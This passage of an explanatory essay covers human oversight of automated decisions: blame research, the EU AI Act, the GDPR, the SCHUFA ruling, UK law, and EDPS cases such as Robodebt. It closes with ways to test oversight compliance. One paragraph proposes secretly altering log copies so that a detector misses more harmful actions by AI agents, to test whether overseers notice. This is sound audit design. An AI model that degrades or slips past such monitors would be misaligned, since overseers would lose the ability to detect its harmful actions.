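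Larger studies of blame have had mixed results. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that people mainly blamed the driver for a crash, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid it, which supports Elish. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham asked 628 people about accidents involving human and machine agents in driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was human or machine. The more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.

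The two findings are consistent if people think a driver who fails to take over has broken a norm. In that case, the rules an organisation writes for its responders also affect who gets blamed. If a hospital tells nurses to check every alarm but sets thresholds that make this impossible, a nurse will have broken a rule whenever a patient is harmed. Users who set their own thresholds can be blamed in a similar way.

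### What the law asks for

European and British law impose several separate requirements. The table shows what a person must be able to do to meet each one, and whether someone who only sets thresholds could do so.

| Rule | What a person must be able to do | Is setting thresholds enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | Yes, if results come back |
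| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(d) | Disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Yes, with the power to switch it off |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Confirm a biometric identification, together with a second person, before anyone acts on it | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take part in a significant decision, with the power to change it | No |
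| UK data protection law | Be meaningfully involved in taking a significant decision | Probably not |

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and much of medicine. The Act excludes military systems, and it doesn't list content filters or coding agents as high-risk categories of their own. When adopted in 2024, it set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

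Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under Article 14(4)(d), someone must be able to override any individual output, but nobody has to review every output. A hiring system could score 10,000 applicants and send only the uncertain ones to a recruiter, as long as someone could still override any of the other scores. That ability is little use if nobody learns when a score is wrong, so the employer would also need a way for rejected applicants to complain.

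The Act also leaves room to argue that point (d) requires too much of some systems. Its list of abilities applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14(3) ties the measures to the system's risk, autonomy and context. Sterz and colleagues conclude that not every high-risk system will need every measure, and that courts will have to decide case by case. A company might say that nobody can override a decision made in milliseconds, and that monitoring plus a stop button is proportionate. A court could accept this for a system that does little harm per decision, but the argument would be weak where a person loses a job or a loan.

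Article 14(5) sets a much stricter rule for identifying people by face or another biometric feature. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, and these authorities account for many of the most important uses.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, focuses on individual decisions rather than whole systems. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from this rule, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Someone who changes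 an alert threshold affects later decisions but doesn't change those already made.

The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that its customers made the decisions. The German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the bank's employee can't explain the score and the agency, which can, would have no duty to do so.

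The judgment and Douer and Meyer's formula are similar in that both concern how much the outcome still depends on a person after the machine produces its output. By either standard, it depends little on a bank employee who refuses every applicant below a cut-off. Setting the cut-off carefully doesn't help the bank under Article 22.

Even so, the GDPR permits fully automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, state their view and contest the result. A bank may therefore use a threshold to decide most cases, as long as it keeps staff who can reopen them. The law requires someone to hear these complaints, which is a separate task from setting the threshold.

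The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and tells organisations to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Someone who chose a threshold six months earlier helped make the rule, but it would stretch the Act's wording to say they took part in each decision. The government can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so a minister could decide whether setting a threshold qualifies. The Act also permits most solely automated decisions, as long as people can learn about them, contest them and obtain human intervention. The stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data.

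The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains why regulators care so much about the individual decision, though it does not interpret the law. It concentrates on real-time oversight because a person can then still stop an output before it hurts someone. Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards comes too late for the people already harmed, and those whose cases are not sampled may never learn of an error.

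The same paper has plenty of evidence that people with power over individual decisions may not use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups to decide how much help each person got. Advisers could override it, but some managers discouraged or forbade this. In Australia, staff were supposed to check the debt notices that the Robodebt system sent to welfare recipients, but managers set volume targets, and many notices went out without proper review. The paper also describes an experiment in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's.

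The law still has reason to require a person who can change a decision, because a claimant with a false debt notice needs somebody who can cancel it. But these cases show that the requirement achieves little if the organisation's targets and settings work against it. The EDPS recommends that organisations presume a system is deciding by itself where operators rely heavily on its recommendations. After a failure, investigators should ask whether the alert thresholds were appropriate and why the operator received so many alerts, not only why the operator missed one.

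### How could anyone test for compliance?

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect inspectors to use one of two methods or combine them. One is a checklist, which an auditor would use to check whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained and warned against trusting the system too much. A checklist is cheap, and small companies could manage it. But a Patriot crew in 2003 might have met many of its requirements, since the crew members had training and could abort a missile in flight.

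A checklist for people who set thresholds could include harder questions: who may change the threshold, how many false alarms the current setting implies are as bad as one miss, when somebody last estimated the number of misses, and how the errors fall on different groups. An organisation that had never thought about its threshold would have to do a calculation to answer the second question, but it could still fill in the form and ignore the answers.

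The other method is to test whether oversight works. Langer and colleagues suggest having people oversee a system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice and correct faulty outputs. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that agencies should have to produce such evidence before they rely on human oversight. If an overseer catches all of 30 planted errors, an inspector can be 95% confident that the overseer would miss fewer than about 10% of errors like them. The test must also contain correct outputs, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 30 errors.

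That procedure suits responders. Threshold-setters need to be tested on whether they notice changes in the system, because that is their job. An inspector could copy the AI company's logs and secretly alter the copy in one of two ways. The first raises every score, which anyone who looks at the number of alerts will notice. The second makes the agents' harmful actions harder to recognise, so the detector misses more of them while the number of alerts hardly changes. A threshold-setter will find this only by looking for harmful actions the detector missed. The inspector could record how many days the threshold-setter took to find the change, and how much of the avoidable harm the new threshold removed.

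Such tests are expensive, and Langer and colleagues doubt that results from one setting will carry over to another. Someone would also have to decide when to repeat them, for instance after each update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first, then a full test where the checklist's results are unclear. European and international bodies are writing technical standards that may settle some of these questions.

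When people disagree about what is fair, no test can show whether a threshold strikes the right balance. For the British police software, no experiment can show whether unequal false matches or unequal success in finding suspects is worse. But an inspector can check whether the people who chose the setting knew how it affected each group, and whether they gave a reason that others could challenge.

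Langer and colleagues also warn that without firm standards, organisations can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. The Swedish mammography researchers avoided this by fixing their limit before the trial began. A regulator could likewise ask a threshold-setter for a written limit on misses and false alarms, a date for checking the system against it, and a named person who must act if the system exceeds it.
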